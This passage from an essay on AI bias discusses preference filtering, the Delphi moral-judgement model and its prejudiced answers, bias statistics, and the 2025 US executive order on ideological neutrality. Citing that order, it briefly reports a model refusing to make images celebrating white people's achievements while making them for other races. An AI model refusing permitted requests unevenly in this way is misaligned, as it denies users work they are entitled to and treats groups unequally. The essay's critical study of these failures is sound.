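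The economist John Harsanyi proposed a narrower exclusion in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). He would ignore antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy or malice. He argued that utilitarian ethics rests on goodwill towards other people, which doesn't require helping them to hurt others. His rule would count the sighted ally's wish but not the onlookers'.

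A lot of prejudice involves no malice. Someone who congratulates a blind person on dressing well may mean it kindly, and an employer who thinks women are too gentle to lead may like women. Even when there is malice, people rarely admit it, so someone else has to judge their motives.

Robert Goodin, a political theorist, called this kind of filtering "laundering preferences" in a 1986 essay of that name. He argued that people filter some of their own preferences when they have to defend their choices in public, since dislike of a group is a poor public argument. A developer could imitate this by asking raters to explain their choices. That would reduce the need for a censor, but raters might learn to give acceptable reasons. For example, a rater prejudiced against speakers of African American English could say that a message sounded unprofessional.

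The main objection to all three proposals is that whoever decides which preferences to exclude may also be prejudiced. Counting every preference does not avoid the problem, however. Gârbacea argues that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral, so a developer who averages them has also made a choice about values.

Gârbacea would limit personalisation when preferences affect other people. For difficult cases, Gârbacea recommends open deliberation with a right to challenge the result, much as legal systems make rules for people who disagree about values. This is a reasonable way to settle who decides, but the procedure would need its own protections for minorities, or the same majority could write the rules.

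### Delphi, a model of crowd morality

The most direct attempt to teach a model majority morality is probably Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Users typed in everyday situations and Delphi judged them. For example, it approved of "helping a friend" but not of "helping a friend spread fake news". In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe taking a language model that had received extra training in common-sense reasoning and training it on 1.7 million examples, each pairing a situation or statement with a judgement.

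The examples came from existing datasets in which crowd workers had judged situations, many taken from Reddit. There were well under 1.7 million separate human judgements, because the researchers made more examples by reversing statements, turning them into questions and adding different contexts to the same action.

Delphi matched the crowd's label on 92.8% of new examples. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, describe the crowd workers as mainly educated, white Americans, so the figure measures agreement with that particular group.

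The public soon found prejudice in Delphi's answers. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, its answer about a white man walking towards you at night was "It's okay", but its answer about a Black man doing the same was racist. Dazed's *An ethical AI trained on human morals has turned racist* reported that Delphi rated being poor as "bad" and being a white man as "more morally acceptable" than being a Black woman. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* found that Delphi's answers were tolerant of wealth, with spending on Christmas presents for one's own children rated acceptable at $15 million and unacceptable only at $15 billion.

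Dazed reported that Delphi's makers acknowledged it probably reflected majority groups in the United States, which they listed as white, heterosexual, able-bodied and housed. Some of the worst answers came from a feature that compared two statements. The site appeared to disable this feature after the complaints, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. Jiang and colleagues later wrote that Delphi was not intended for such comparisons.

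Users shared the most shocking answers, so these examples don't show how often Delphi was prejudiced. Jiang and colleagues tested this more systematically by combining 38 human rights with 213 identities to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them. These errors were most common in statements about poor and homeless people, and there were none in statements about gender or sexual orientation groups.

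The test probably missed much of Delphi's bias. Delphi affirmed every right for gay people, yet it also answered that "being straight is more morally acceptable than being gay". Asking whether a named group has rights tests for overt bias, and models often pass such tests while showing bias in other ways. The results for disability are even less informative. Delphi made errors in that category only for non-disabled people, able-bodied people and people of short stature. Jiang and colleagues suggest that errors about privileged identities arise because people seldom mention such an identity except to criticise the privilege.

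### The critics, the reply and the revisions

In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) disputed the claim that Delphi had learned from diverse moral views, because the available information suggested that its annotators were mostly white and North American. They also wrote that a majority vote among three workers had set the training labels. Jiang and colleagues' revised paper describes that vote only as a way of scoring Delphi's answers. If the revised paper is right, majority opinion entered Delphi mainly through the choice of workers and ordinary training on their pooled judgements.

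Talat and colleagues' main objection would apply to any crowd, however diverse. They argue that a model's answer of "it's wrong" is an instruction about how to behave, whatever its makers intended. A survey can show that people disagree, but Delphi could output only one verdict. Users also could not argue with the people whose judgements it was trained on.

Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi predicts what people believe and does not establish what is right. They accept that common beliefs can support harmful arrangements. In their 2025 paper, they say that Delphi is not ready to guide everyday moral decisions, and they follow Rawls in arguing that principles of justice should both draw on common moral opinion and correct it.

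The distinction between description and instruction is sound, but Delphi's answers did not reflect it. Answers such as "It's wrong" left out who made the judgement. Wording such as "Most of the American workers surveyed thought this was wrong" would have given readers a description they could question.

The researchers also built a revised model, Delphi+. They took 78,131 questions that the public had asked Delphi, many about race, gender and other identities, and had at least three workers check each answer. When workers disagreed, the researchers kept the different answers. The table shows how often each version denied a human right.

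| Identities | Delphi | Delphi+ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.30% | 0.68% |
| Socio-economic status | 6.07% | 2.02% |
| Race and ethnicity | 0.63% | 0.13% |
| Disability | 0.39% | 0.39% |
| Religion | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Gender | 0% | 0% |
| Sexual orientation | 0% | 0% |

Crowd workers supplied the new labels too, so part of the original problem was probably that the first collection contained too few questions about these subjects. This is encouraging for crowd judgement. But the researchers still had to decide which questions to ask, which weakens Jiang and colleagues' argument that learning from a crowd reduces the influence of researchers' own values.

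Another version, Delphi-Hybrid, combines Delphi's predictions with ten moral principles, such as "do not kill", and looks for the verdict that involves the fewest contradictions. It was a response to errors like approving of genocide "if it creates jobs". Accuracy rose by 3.7% on difficult cases from the public and fell by 2.0% on the original collection. Some loss of agreement with the crowd is expected because the system can overrule it.

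### Should a model describe the world as it is?

People often defend models that reproduce group patterns by saying the models are accurate. Most nurses are women, for example, and a chatbot that told a student otherwise would be wrong. Anyone who wanted more men to become nurses would also need the true figure.

This defence works only if the pattern is true, and some patterns that models learn are false. Online images exaggerate women's youth, for example, and arrest records can exaggerate crime in heavily policed areas. In these cases, accuracy is a reason to correct the model.

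Describing a true pattern is different from applying it to a person. Most nurses are women, but the nurse in a particular story or job application may not be. A model can give the correct percentage when asked without assuming that a nursing applicant is a woman.

The difficult cases are those in which applying the pattern makes predictions more accurate. Suppose an employer uses a test that measures ability imperfectly. Under standard statistical assumptions, the best guess about an applicant is

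w × (applicant's score) + (1 − w) × (average for the applicant's group)

where w, between 0 and 1, is the reliability of the test. Suppose two applicants both score 70, but one comes from a group that averages 60 and the other from a group that averages 50. If w is 0.5, the best guesses are 65 and 60.

Using the group average lowers the employer's average error, but one applicant loses five points because of how other people scored. The objection is moral, so a more accurate group average would not resolve it. Better information about the applicants does help. With a test reliability of 0.9, the guesses are 69 and 68, one point apart.

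American courts have sometimes sided with the applicant in this argument. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not make women pay more into a pension fund than men, even though women live longer on average.

### When is it right to treat groups differently?

Ignoring group differences can also be a mistake, as the example of heart attacks in women showed. Giving a blind candidate the same printed exam as everyone else is unfair, even though it treats all candidates the same.

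Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, tested whether models recognise when a difference between groups matters. They wrote 16,000 questions across eight scenarios and tested ten models. In one legal example, compulsory military service in the United States applies to men but not to women. In another example, about harm, calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more damage than calling a girl one. Recognising relevant differences was a separate skill from being fair in the usual sense, and existing methods of reducing bias could make models worse at it.

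They also distinguish between questions based on facts, on values and on associations. Anyone can check the law on military service, but the answer key for the question about insults reflects someone's values, so a model's score on that question partly measures its agreement with whoever wrote the key.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) offers a more hopeful explanation of the models' mistakes. It suggests that models can often recognise the relevant difference but fall back on treating everyone the same because that is simpler. Across four benchmarks and ten models, having the model identify any difference that mattered before making a decision worked significantly better than asking for a decision straight away. If the explanation is right, developers may be able to fix some of these errors by changing how they ask the question, without collecting new judgements.

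### Do corrections impose developers' politics?

Correcting a majority's view means replacing it with someone else's, often a technology company's. The US government objected to this in *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. The order claims that "diversity, equity, and inclusion" leads developers to put preferred outcomes before the truth. Its examples include a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and Vikings, and one that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but did so for people of other races.

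The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis. They must also be politically neutral, which means developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless users ask for them or can easily find out about them. The order does not regulate what companies sell to the public.

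The concern has some basis. Overcorrection may be why many recent models favoured women or Black applicants in hiring tests. A company that corrects a model used by millions of people also has a great deal of influence that nobody voted to give it.

However, the neutrality principle restricts corrections more than inherited prejudice. A developer who changes how often a model makes surgeons female acts intentionally, but one who leaves the pattern from web text unchanged may not, even if it exaggerates the real imbalance. The truthfulness principle might cover a false factual claim about women, but probably not a long series of stories about male surgeons.

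The two principles can also conflict. The order objects to models that incorporate concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", but a truthful answer about why employers contacted fewer applicants with distinctively Black names might have to discuss both.

Some critics doubt that neutrality is possible. Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, called the idea "unworkable" in an article by The American Bazaar, and predicted that companies would change their models' answers to suit the politics of the time. The technologist Sahota, whom Allyn (2025) interviewed for NPR, asked whether a statement about the importance of measles vaccination now counts as political.

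Both sides could accept disclosure as one remedy. The order lets companies meet part of the neutrality principle by publishing documents such as a model's specifications, test results or system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Talat and colleagues, who worry about majority prejudice rather than corrections to it, also want the values behind a system to be open to challenge. But companies can disclose only the choices they know about. A stereotype that a model learned from web text won't appear in its instructions, so finding it takes testing.
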